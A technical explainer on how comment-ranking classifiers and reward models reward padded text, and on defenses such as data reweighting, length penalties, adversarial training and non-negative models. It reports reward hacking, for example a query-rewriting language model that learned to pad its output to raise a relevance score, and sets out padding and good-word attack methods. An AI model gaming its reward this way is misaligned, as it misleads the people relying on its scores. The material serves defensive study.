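The baseline beat ranking by length alone by a statistically significant margin. But ranking by length, which anyone can exploit with padding, still came second, ahead of the method the site was using. A site that compared a new ranking only with its old one could therefore switch to ranking by length alone and see an improvement.

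In a second round on 66 articles, the experts compared the baseline with the four models in the first table. Model-17 did best, with a mean rank of 3.11 against 3.86 for the baseline, and the experts reported few critical errors in its lists. (The five mean ranks add up to 17.65, but ranking five lists from 1 to 5 should give 15, so the experts may have ranked another list.) The service adopted Model-17 over a combination of 12 models with a slightly higher NDCG, because the combination would have been too hard to maintain and too slow.

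This case is good evidence that scoring long comments separately can reveal a fault that overall figures miss. It is weaker evidence that adding long comments fixes the fault, because the competition compared models on the enlarged data and did not compare results before and after the addition. Participants also ran the test themselves and could resubmit as often as they liked, so the NDCG figures may be slightly too high. The experts used separate articles, which avoids that problem. None of the tests used deliberately padded text.

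### Balancing the training data

Adding long comments doesn't stop length from predicting the label if most of them are constructive. To break that link, a builder can sort the comments into length bands and give good and poor comments equal influence within each band. The weight for each comment is:

weight = comments in the band ÷ (2 × comments in the band with the same label)

Training multiplies each comment's error by its weight, so a comment with a weight of 2.5 counts as much as two and a half ordinary ones. Here is an invented set of 1,000 comments:

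| Comments | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, constructive | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Long, poor | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Short, constructive | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Short, poor | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |

Before weighting, the rule "long means constructive" is right for 800 of the 1,000 comments, or 80%. After weighting, the comments it gets right carry 500 of the total weight of 1,000, or 50%, which is no better than chance. The rule therefore doesn't help a model trained on the weighted set, which has to use other features to separate good comments from poor ones.

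Matching does the same by discarding comments, keeping 100 of each kind and dropping the other 600. Weighting wastes less data. Its effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 640 here, compared with the 400 comments that matching leaves.

Two bands are too few in practice, because longer comments within the "long" band will probably still be better on average. Narrower bands reduce this problem, but some of the bands for long comments may contain almost no poor ones. Those few poor comments would then get very large weights, including any that the crowd had mislabelled. The builder can check the result by training a length-only model on the weighted data. If that model still does clearly better than chance on weighted test comments, the bands are too wide.

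The Yelp experiments described earlier suggest that balancing length across labels helps, because RoBERTa hardly relied on length when the positive and negative reviews in its training data had similar lengths.

But Yelp reviewers weren't trying to fool the model, and comments that are naturally long and poor differ from padded ones. Many of the natural ones are probably rants, pasted text or digressions, and a model can learn to mark down a 300-word rant for its insults and capital letters. A dismissive remark followed by 80 words of polite filler has few of those signs. Its formal words and connectives may still be more common in the good comments within each length band, so a model that gives no credit for length can still reward the filler.

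*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a similar weakness in chatbot training. Optimising text for a score produces kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's training data, and the score for such text depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

A builder can fill part of this gap by making poor examples. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) sort chatbot answers into five length bands. They then degrade answers, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information, while keeping the length roughly the same. Their reward model learns to score the original above the degraded version, and length can't explain the difference. The same method would turn a 120-word comment with evidence into a 120-word comment without it. The result resembles padding more than a rant does.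 Because it still differs from a short comment that someone has stretched, Kim and colleagues also train on deliberately lengthened text.

### Subtracting length from the score

Builders can also leave the training data alone and charge for each word:

corrected score = score − α × number of words

This is easy to add to any model, but it assumes that the hundredth word has the same effect as the tenth. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues criticise earlier corrections for assuming a linear effect, and learn its shape instead. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, a 2024 paper on reward models, estimates the length effect from a batch of texts the model has already scored, without retraining it. One version fits a smooth curve to the average score at each length, then subtracts the curve's value from each text's score. According to *Brevity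 is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this approach raised results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models.

Subtracting such a curve also removes the credit that longer comments earn by giving real reasons, as described earlier for LLM judges. The next table uses invented numbers to compare this method with subtracting only the effect of filler. In this example, comments of about 20 words average −1.5 and comments of about 100 words average +1.4, a difference of 2.9. In a paired padding test, 80 words of filler add 1.1.

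| Version of a poor comment | Raw score | After subtracting the average for its length | After subtracting only the filler effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 words | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| With 80 words of padding | −0.9 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| With 80 words of reasons and evidence | +0.4 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Subtracting the full curve makes padding lower a comment's score, but it also penalizes writers for adding reasons. Subtracting the measured filler effect removes the gain from padding and still leaves a gain of 1.3 for adding reasons.

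A third option is to learn the length effect as a separate term during training and drop it at scoring:

in training: log-odds of "constructive" = quality(text) + a × length

at scoring: score = quality(text)

The length term can account for the effect of length, so less of that effect needs to go into the quality term. But the separation may be incomplete, because a neural network that reads the text can still estimate its length. Some reward models therefore have separate outputs for quality and length, and are trained with an extra condition. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) push the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's correlation with length as high as possible. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a training term that discourages the reward model from relying on length, which worked better than giving an ordinary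 reward model a length penalty.

*CoLD* combines several of these methods. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each token and trains a second model to estimate how much of the score comes from a wordy style. Random noise in the second model's input discourages it from learning the content. In one test, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and the reward model picked one. It picked a correct solution for 44.8% of the problems both without any correction and with only the fixed length penalty, and for 49.2% with the full method. A fitted length curve, the kind of correction that had helped on RewardBench, lowered the figure to 39.0%. A correction that works on one kind of text can make results worse on another, so success with chatbot answers is weak evidence that a correction will work on comments.

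A hard limit on length is no substitute for a correction. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrote users' queries for a video search engine and learned to pad them. It added clauses that mentioned several possible meanings, because the engine's relevance model slightly favoured queries with broader keyword coverage. The system scored only the text up to a fixed limit, so padding within the limit still paid off, and anything beyond it went unnoticed. The remedy included multiplying the reward by a factor that falls with length:

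factor = (target length ÷ actual length)^λ if the text is longer than the target, otherwise 1

With a target of 50 words and λ = 0.5, a 100-word text keeps 71% of its reward and a 40-word text keeps all of it. A comment site could apply the same scaling to a probability or another positive score, but this would also lower the score of every good comment over the target. A character limit on the comment form has the same weakness as the search engine's cap. Yahoo's 400-character limit, for example, leaves plenty of room for filler.

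### Editing the model itself

Newer methods edit the network's internal values instead of its final score. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for the neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity rises or falls most consistently with length, bold text and three other surface features. When the model scores a text, they replace each of these neurons' values with that neuron's median from a validation set. They edit less than 2% of the neurons.

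They compared this with a penalty of 0.001 points per character and with a fitted length curve. The table shows how often one reward model, FsfairX, chose the better of two answers. It groups RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer is longer. In the easy part of RM-Bench, another test, the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard part the worse answer does.

| Correction | RewardBench, better answer longer | RewardBench, better answer shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
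|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Penalty per character | 93% | 85% | 82% | 60% |
| Fitted length curve | 93% | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| Neuron edit | 95% | 78% | 89% | 49% |

On RewardBench, the two simple corrections gained seven or eight points where the better answer was shorter and lost about two where it was longer. On RM-Bench, the fitted curve gained 30 points on the hard pairs and lost 29 on the easy ones, so it mostly replaced a preference for longer answers with a preference for shorter ones. Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron edit as a way to avoid this trade-off, but it changed almost nothing for FsfairX. On a smaller reward model, it gained about two points on the hard pairs and lost half a point on the easy ones.

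*One Bias After Another* removes a direction instead of neurons. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, h, before its last layer converts them into a score. The researchers average h over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same questions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a "length direction", p. They then remove whatever part of h lies along it:

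h′ = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the text lies along the length direction. If p · h is 3 for some text and the last layer adds 0.5 to the score for each unit along p, the edit lowers that text's score by 1.5.

In an older reward model with a strong preference for length, the edit cut the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The average accuracy of five reward models on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. This method suits comment classifiers because the pairs from a paired padding test can supply the two averages. However, it can remove only the part of the effect that lies along a single direction, and different kinds of padding may have different directions.

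*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights of the last layer. It prepares separate corrections for length, confidence and other attributes, each as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out data by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it applies the corrections for the attributes that seem to affect the scores most, which it selects without new labels. Across five reward models, applying several corrections together raised accuracy by an average of 7 to 18 points on three tests, a larger gain than either of two kinds of retraining produced.

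A site could use the same approach to adapt a classifier trained on someone else's comments. But those tests focus on the biases the method is meant to correct. At least one consists of RM-Bench's hard pairs, on which even a crude length penalty does well. The automatic choice also has a weakness when applied to comments, because it selects attributes that vary with the score, and length will do so in any good comment-quality classifier.

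### Overcorrection

Correcting for length can also make the scores less accurate. In the weighted set of 1,000 comments, a long comment is as likely to be poor as good, although 80% of the original long comments were good. A model that fits the weighted data well therefore scores every long comment about 1.4 too low in log-odds and every short one about 1.4 too high. The builder could restore the accuracy by adding 1.4 back to the scores of long comments, but this would also restore the bonus for padding.

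Bu and colleagues used a set of human preferences between answers to measure the damage to reward models. The table groups the errors by whether people preferred the longer answer.

| Training method | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy | Errors, longer answer preferred | Errors, longer answer not preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| Length-balanced data | −0.11 | 59% | 44% | 37% |
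| Separate length output, dropped at scoring | −0.07 | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| Length output weighted by question | −0.02 | 63% | 30% | 47% |

Balancing the data and dropping the length output both removed the positive correlation but more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. Some of these may not be real errors, because length could also have swayed the people who chose the longer answers.

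The last row is the group's own method. It keeps the length output but weights it according to the question, since a request for an explanation needs a longer answer than a simple factual question. A comment site could similarly weight length according to the article, for example by giving it more weight under a policy essay than under a match report. Attackers would then gain most from padding comments under the essays.

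Overcorrection also affects models in current use. Newer reward models prefer concise answers, which *One Bias After Another* attributes to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

A correlation measured across all prompts can hide a length bias among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested the fitted length curve on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. Readers of a comment section see comments on one article at a time, so a site should check the correlation within each thread.

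The paired padding test is a safer way to choose the strength of a correction. The builder can increase the strength until padding no longer raises the score, then stop, even if the score still correlates with length. After each increase, the builder should also count how many long constructive comments fall below the threshold. If that number rises while padding still raises the score, this kind of correction is too crude for the model.

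### When the problem moves elsewhere

Removing the reward for length doesn't stop people from looking for other ways to raise their scores. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias shifts exploitation to another.

Penalising length can make a chatbot more confident and less accurate. Researchers showed this by training a small chatbot to write answers that a reward model scored highly, using length penalties of three strengths, including zero, with four training runs at each. From no penalty to the strongest, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA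 accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

In a comment section, people who want their comments at the top optimise for the model's score. If a site removes the bonus for length, they may try connectives, unsourced statistics, politicians' names or a more confident tone. Correcting for length at scoring leaves the model's preference for these features in place. Retraining on data balanced for length could even strengthen that preference, because a model that can no longer use length has to rely more on whatever else predicts the label.

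Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed only on a fixed set of texts, such as a test set, can tell a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every text is known. The outcome depends on what people or models write once they start working towards the corrected score, and those texts are not in the set. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reports enough evidence to rule out substitution.

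A recommended test is to optimise text against the corrected score and measure features other than length. For a comment classifier, the builder could take 100 poor comments and have a language model write 50 versions of each, without adding reasons or facts. The builder would then compare the versions that the old classifier scores highest with those that the corrected one scores highest. If the corrected classifier's top versions are shorter but contain more connectives or sound more certain, and people still judge them poor, the weakness has moved from length to those features. The test covers only features that someone thought to measure, so it's worth having a moderator read the top versions as well.

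## Training on padded examples and limiting what added text can do

A classifier that gives no credit for length can still reward the connectives and formal words that come with padding. Adversarial training deals with padding more directly by adding padded poor comments, still labelled as poor, to the training data. Attackers can similarly fool hate-speech detectors by appending harmless words, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) reports that most published defences use adversarial training. A stricter approach changes how the model computes its score so that added text can't raise it, whatever the training data contained.

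### Building the padded training set

1. Take comments that raters found poor, from the training set only. If padded versions of test comments get into the training data, the test results will look too good.
2. Pad each comment in several ways, as in the label audit, and vary the amount and position of the padding. Keep the label "poor".
3. Add long comments that deserve a good label. Some can be short constructive comments with further reasons or evidence. Others can be poor comments that someone has improved with real reasons, provided that raters now find them constructive.
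4. Retrain the model on the old and new comments together.
5. Run the paired padding test with a kind of padding that the training data does not contain. Then repeat the training, leaving out a different kind each time.

Skipping the third step can seriously harm the model. In the invented set of 1,000 comments used earlier, 400 of the 500 long comments were constructive. Padding each of the 400 short, poor comments in four ways adds 1,600 long, poor ones. The share of long comments that are constructive falls from 80% to 19%, so the model would probably learn that long comments are bad. Weighting by length band can correct the imbalance, but those 400 comments would then have to represent every kind of good long comment.

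In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) added words typical of legitimate mail to half of the spam in their test set. With 500 added words, the recall of an ordinary logistic regression filter fell from 0.986 to 0.567. Adding ten such words to half of the training spam raised the 0.567 figure by about 32%. But with 30 or more words added to the training spam, the filter began to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam, which could lead it to block mail from honest senders.

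The most useful training examples are probably matched pairs like those in the paired padding test, in which the same poor comment gains 80 words of either filler or reasons and evidence. The filler version keeps the label "poor", and the other becomes "constructive" if raters agree. Both versions have the same length and topic, so the model has to use the added content to tell them apart. Without such pairs, it may not learn to do this. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), automatic essay graders responded to added lines from songs and speeches much as they did to relevant additions.

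If a language model writes the filler, it should also write up the real reasons from a person's notes. Otherwise the classifier could learn to mark down the model's style, which would penalize honest commenters who use a language model to edit their drafts.

### Padding that the model has not seen

Training favours any rule that separates the padded examples from the good comments, and the easiest rule may have little to do with the comments' arguments. If the filler in the training data often includes "this is an important issue for all of us", the model can learn to stop rewarding that phrase. This would not stop an attacker who writes different filler.

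*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) points out that training on altered toxic comments requires the defender to know which words the attacker will use, and the attacker can easily change them. The model may also fit the altered examples too closely and do worse on ordinary text. Jorgensen and colleagues likewise caution that retraining on padded spam works only if attackers reuse the same words. They drew the added words in their training and test spam from the same list of 1,000.

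Training on several kinds of attack seems to help. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), models trained this way resisted a kind left out of training better than models trained on one kind. This may be because a new attack often shares some features with a known one.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, measured how far the protection extends to disguises missing from the training data. They trained BERT to detect spam text messages, then disguised the spam in nine ways. They trained one version on a full range of disguises and another on only two, inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows the share of spam each version caught under three disguises that the second version had never seen.

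| Disguise | No adversarial training | Trained on two other disguises | Trained on the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Hidden characters that reorder the text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over almost completely to similar disguises and much less well to different ones. On the five disguises most like inserted letters, the version of BERT trained on two disguises was at most 2.3 points behind the version trained on the full set. But BERT had caught 94% to 97% of these without any adversarial training, so there was little left to gain. Only look-alike letters had greatly lowered its detection rate. For these, training on the two other disguises closed about two thirds of the gap but still let a fifth of the spam through.

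These disguises alter characters and add no filler, so the percentages are weak evidence about padding. They are still a reason to make the left-out kind of padding as different as possible from the kinds used in training, because a test that only swaps one set of stock phrases for another would be easy to pass.

Adversarial training also had a small drawback, raising the share of legitimate messages that BERT wrongly flagged from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from about 15 to 41 of the 5,000 in the test set.

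Combining different models can catch some of what adversarial training misses. Without adversarial training, Salman and colleagues' fastText, LSTM and BERT models caught 33%, 72% and 41% of the spam with look-alike letters. Blocking a message if any of the three flagged it caught 83%. The equivalent for comments is to promote only those that every model rates as constructive, but then one mistaken model can keep a good comment from being promoted. Combining models also helps only if they have different weaknesses, and three classifiers trained on C3 could easily all rely on length.

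A separate detector for unusual text is another option. The detector in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) identified nonsense essays generated from keywords. It had more trouble with essays that repeated only a few sentences, which padded comments may well resemble.

### Making it impossible for added words to help

Adversarial training makes padding less likely to work but guarantees nothing. For spam, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built filters in which no added word can make a message look more legitimate. The simplest is a logistic regression:

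log-odds of spam = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n, with every w_i ≥ 0

Here x_i is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. The constant b is negative, so a message counts as legitimate until it contains enough words typical of spam. Whenever a training step makes a weight negative, the program resets it to zero, so words typical of legitimate mail end up with no weight.

Suppose b is −2, "mortgage" adds 1.5 and "refinance" adds 1.2. A message with both words has log-odds of 0.7, or a 67% probability of being spam. In an ordinary filter, "meeting" might have a weight of −0.9, and adding it would lower the probability to 45%. In the constrained filter its weight is zero, so the probability stays at 67%. To lower it, the spammer has to remove "mortgage" or "refinance", which may spoil the message.

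Fleshman and colleagues tested this on two public email collections. They assumed the attacker knew every weight and could add the most helpful words.

| Collection and filter | Accuracy without attack | Precision | Recall | Added words that get all spam through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 0.974 | 0.993 | 7 |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 0.912 | 0.820 | No number is enough |
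| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 4 |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 0.962 | 0.940 | No number is enough |

The non-negative filter protects completely against added words but loses a lot of accuracy on the 2006 collection. About 66% of those emails were spam, so blocking everything would have been about 66% accurate. The non-negative filter's precision and recall imply that it blocked roughly 15% of legitimate mail. Fleshman and colleagues consider some loss of accuracy acceptable because the ordinary filters fail completely under attack. They suggest a site could run an ordinary model and switch to the non-negative one when it suspects an attack.

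The constraint also works on a neural network if the values entering the last layer and that layer's weights are all non-negative. Fleshman and colleagues used it in a network that detects malicious programs from their raw bytes. Attackers who appended unused bytes could get 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary network but only 0.6% past the constrained one.

Those last few got through because of a length cue. The network extended every file to a fixed size with an end-of-file symbol. Malicious files in the training data were probably shorter on average, so they contained more of these symbols, and the network learned to treat the symbol as weak evidence of malware. Appending any bytes, even random ones, replaced some of the symbols and lowered the file's malware score. Many text classifiers also fill short inputs up to a fixed length with a blank symbol. Their builders should keep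 the blanks from affecting the score, for example by representing them as zeros throughout training.

In a quality ranking, the attacker wants a higher score, so the constraint has to work the other way round. For any comment x and any added text y:

score(x + y) ≤ score(x)

This would rule out padding attacks that only add text, but it would also prevent honest elaboration from raising a comment's score. If a commenter opens with a bare opinion and then gives three reasons and a source, the whole comment can never score higher than the opinion alone. A blank comment would score highest, and "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!" would do well because it contains nothing objectionable.

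Spam filters can work this way because they look for something bad that is present in the message. The main fault in C3 comments is a lack of substance, which means something good is missing. A site could use a constrained model to detect insults, so that polite filler can't make up for them. A separate model could score reasons and evidence, but it would still need adversarial training and a padding test.

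### Scoring a comment in segments

A less drastic method is to score a text in parts. Jorgensen and colleagues tried several ways of dividing emails into segments. They used multiple-instance learning, in which each training label applies to a whole text but the model scores its segments. Their filter treats an email as spam if at least one segment is spam, so good words in one segment can't cancel out spam in another.

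| How the filter divides an email | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (logistic regression) | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Top half and bottom half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Spam-like, neutral and legitimate words | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the test spam contained added words, so the overall detection rate overstates how well the ordinary filter handled padding. If the filter still caught nearly all the unpadded spam, it caught only about 15% of the padded spam.

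Splitting emails in half helped less because a long addition extends into both halves. Spreading the good words through the message, with three before and three after every six words of spam, lowered recall further, to 0.506. Sorting the words by type avoids this problem because a word's position doesn't matter. But an attacker who knew the training data and the filter's features could still reduce its precision to 0.772 and its recall to 0.743.

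Fleshman and colleagues note that their non-negative filter did better than this on the same 2006 collection. The comparison is not quite fair, since their filter used 10,000 words as features and the other filter used 500. When Jorgensen and colleagues kept only the spam-like words, added words had no effect on their filter either, but its recall never rose above 0.757. This suggests that ignoring all the signs that a text is good hurts a filter's performance, whichever method it uses to ignore them.

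To rank comments, a site needs a rule for combining segment scores. The table compares three rules on invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Comment | Segment scores | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor comment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with two segments of filler | 2, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| The same, with two segments of reasons and evidence | 2, 8, 7 | 5.7 | 8 | 2 |
| Good comment | 8, 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 7 |
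| The same, with a weaker closing remark | 8, 7, 4 | 6.3 | 8 | 4 |

Taking the minimum of the segment scores has the same effect as the non-negative constraint. Neither padding nor evidence can raise the score, and one weak remark lowers an honest writer's score by three points. Under the mean, filler moves the score towards its own score of 5, so padding helps any comment that scores below 5. Under the maximum, filler can raise a lower score to 5 but no further. A single good sentence copied from someone else would raise it to 8, so the maximum works best together with duplicate detection.

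If the site promotes only comments that score at least 6, filler that scores 5 fails under all three rules. Segment scoring therefore helps only if the model gives filler a low score when it stands alone. Making the segments roughly equal in length also stops the model from rewarding longer ones. Overlapping the segments can help honest writers whose claim would otherwise be in one segment and their evidence in the next.

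The formula that Jorgensen and colleagues use would be a poor choice for ranking comments. It is a smoother version of "at least one", which for a quality score would be:

probability of "constructive" = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Here p_i is the probability that segment i is constructive. A poor comment with a probability of 10% and four segments of filler at 20% each would score 1 − 0.9 × 0.8⁴, or 63%. This effect is harmless in a spam filter, where extra segments can only make an email look more like spam, but in a quality ranking it would once again reward length.

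### Writers who keep adapting

All these defences would face people who can see which comments do well and change how they write. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with product descriptions and web documents, using 20 queries in each of six areas, including retail, news and debate, and five to ten documents per query.

In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for every query. A logistic regression then found the five features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top 10% from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring those features closer to the average of the top 10%, with instructions to keep the facts and roughly the same length. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged quality. The ranker stayed the same for all 20 rounds.

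Gao and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a document's quality and how closely it matched the winning features fell in all six areas, from an average of about 0.12 at the start to 0.05 after 20 rounds. Matching those features therefore became an even weaker sign of good writing. When the targets were random features instead, the correlation changed by +0.001 in retail (compared with −0.047 in the main simulation), +0.014 in debate (−0.065) and −0.036 in news (−0.104), so rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain the fall.

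The effect is small, and the correlation was weak from the start. In news, it was 0.164 at the start, 0.191 after 15 rounds and 0.060 by round 20. Average quality hardly changed in most areas and rose in retail. The correlation also compares quality with five features of the winners rather than with the rankings, so it doesn't directly show that worse documents reached the top.

The simulation also did not test padding, because the researchers rejected any rewrite whose length changed by more than half, even though word count was often among the features that best predicted success in retail and books. The simulated writers had unusually clear information about what the ranker favoured, and they were mostly honest, with invented facts in only 3.4% of the 3,472 rewrites checked. Commenters would have less information and be less honest. The simulation is still a reason to repeat padding tests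 after launch, because a feature that indicates quality today may become less reliable once people start writing to match it.

### Measures outside the model

A site can also limit what padding achieves without changing the classifier. Each of these measures has some cost for honest users.

The simplest limit is a cap on comment length. A generous cap, such as Yahoo's, leaves plenty of room for padding. A 100-word cap would leave much less, but it would have excluded roughly 9% of the Disqus comments described earlier, and the average New York Times Pick is longer than 100 words.

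Limiting how much of a comment the model reads restricts honest users less, because they can still post the whole text. One spam filter that Jorgensen and colleagues tested read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and adding good words at the end harmed it relatively little. When they raised the limit to 5,000 and then 10,000 bytes, recall under attack fell to 0.702 and 0.627. But an attacker can still put the padding first, and an honest commenter whose best point comes late would lose credit for it.

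Author history is harder to fake than text, but it offers little protection if opening a new account is easy. When testing spam apps, Salman and colleagues got around sender reputation by registering a new SIM card. Relying on history mostly hurts newcomers, whose first good comments will rank lower than they deserve. The history should come from moderators' decisions, because a record of past classifier scores would also reward people for past padding.

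Moderators probably make the best use of their time by reviewing the top-ranked comments. If a page shows ten comments and each takes 30 seconds to check, a discussion takes five minutes. A site with 200 discussions a day would need nearly 17 hours of work daily, so it might check only the busiest. Reviewing comments before they appear delays honest ones too, while reviewing them afterwards leaves padded ones on the page for a while. Moderators also need to know what padding looks like, since even experts in the NeurIPS trial gave padded reviews higher scores.

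An automatic padding detector could choose comments for review, but it shouldn't demote them by itself, because many of its flags may be wrong if padding is rare. Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained spam classifier caught 98.66% of spam and wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages. At those rates, if 5% of messages are spam, about one flag in seven is wrong. If only 1% of comments were padded, a padding detector with the same error rates would be wrong in about 45% of its flags.

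Regular retraining lets the model learn from padding that moderators have found. Lowd and Meek suggested it as a defence against good word attacks, and it is easiest to justify when the same kinds of padding keep returning. Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race, because the designer always responds to the last attack. They recommend simulating the next attack as well. This doesn't end the race, but each new attack should be harder to find, so the model should need attention less often.

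Retraining can also go wrong when attackers write part of the training data. Jorgensen and colleagues describe earlier research in which attackers damaged classifiers by planting chosen features in correctly labeled training examples. If people who pad their comments all start using "according to the report", a retrained model may give lower scores to honest comments that cite reports. Before each new version goes live, the builder can run it on a fixed set of good comments that contain such phrases and check that their scores have not fallen.

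## Testing separately by source and by length

A test set often mixes comments from several sites. If the good ones come mostly from one site and the poor ones from another, a model can do well by recognising the site, and a single score for the whole set will hide this. Per-source evaluation reveals it by reporting performance separately for each site or dataset. A similar breakdown by length shows whether the model ranks long, poor comments above short, good ones.

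### A dataset in which the site gives away the label

The Times and Yahoo training set in *Classifying Constructive Comments* is an extreme case, because every constructive comment in it is a New York Times Pick and every non-constructive one comes from Yahoo News. A model could get every label right by recognising the site from its style or topics, without judging whether the comments are constructive.

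Kolhatkar and Taboada, two of the authors, had built an earlier version of this set for *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments* (2017), because they needed labels for individual comments and found no suitable collection. They used the Picks as good examples, but they could not use the newspaper's other comments as bad ones, because moderators pick only a few out of thousands and pass over many good ones. They took the bad examples from Yahoo instead. The Picks averaged 132 words and the Yahoo comments 47, so a model could also succeed by counting words.

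The Yahoo labels can also be wrong for individual comments. For *Finding Good Conversations Online*, Napoles, Tetreault and colleagues (2017) asked annotators whether whole threads were constructive. Kolhatkar and Taboada then counted every comment in a non-constructive thread as non-constructive, even a thoughtful reply in a flame war. The annotators often disagreed about the threads too. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 among trained editors and 0.52 among crowd workers, and the two groups' majority verdicts matched on only 61% of 300 threads.

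The early models probably made limited use of which site a comment came from. A model that recognised the site perfectly would have scored an F1 of 1.0 on held-out comments from the same mixture, but Kolhatkar and Taboada's biLSTM scored 0.86. It scored 0.81 on 1,121 comments from The Globe and Mail, compared with 0.71 when trained on Yahoo threads alone. They conclude that Picks are better examples of constructive comments. That is plausible, but long Picks also teach a model to reward length, and a model using only length scored 0.79 on the same Globe and Mail comments.

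Stronger models may exploit the source more. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular fake-news corpus in which the real articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from other outlets. A simple word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.99 on it, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did slightly better. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, both ranked true and false statements little better than chance. (LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.)

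Verma also tested on topics missing from the training data, using the same corpus. DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision, a measure of ranking quality, while the simple classifier lost 5.2. Another simple classifier still had an F1 of 0.93 after Verma removed the 1,000 words with the largest weights, so deleting a few telltale words would not have solved the problem.

### How well models trained on C3 transfer

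Kolhatkar and colleagues trained models on C3 and tested them on the Times and Yahoo set, then did the reverse. The table gives F1 scores.

| What the model used | Trained and tested on C3 | Trained on C3, tested on Times and Yahoo | Trained on Times and Yahoo, tested on C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Words and short phrases | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
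| CNN | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The first and last columns use the same test comments, so the differences between them come from the training data. Switching from C3's training set to the Times and Yahoo data lowered the length model's score by 17 points, while the model using words and phrases gained two. The Times and Yahoo set is about three times as large, which may have helped. A length rule learned on one set of sites evidently doesn't fit another newspaper without adjustment.

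The cut-off may be much of the problem. The midpoint between the average lengths of the Picks and the Yahoo comments is 89 words. In Kolhatkar and Taboada's Globe and Mail data, constructive comments averaged 100 words and the others 24, so the midpoint is 62. A model with a cut-off near 89 words would reject many good Globe and Mail comments of 70 or 80 words, even if longer comments there are still better on the whole. A bad cut-off and a bad ranking can both lower F1, so a low score doesn't identify the cause. F1 also depends on the proportion of each class in the test set. In Verma's test on new topics, the simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but it was 0.94 once the test set had the original proportion of fake articles.

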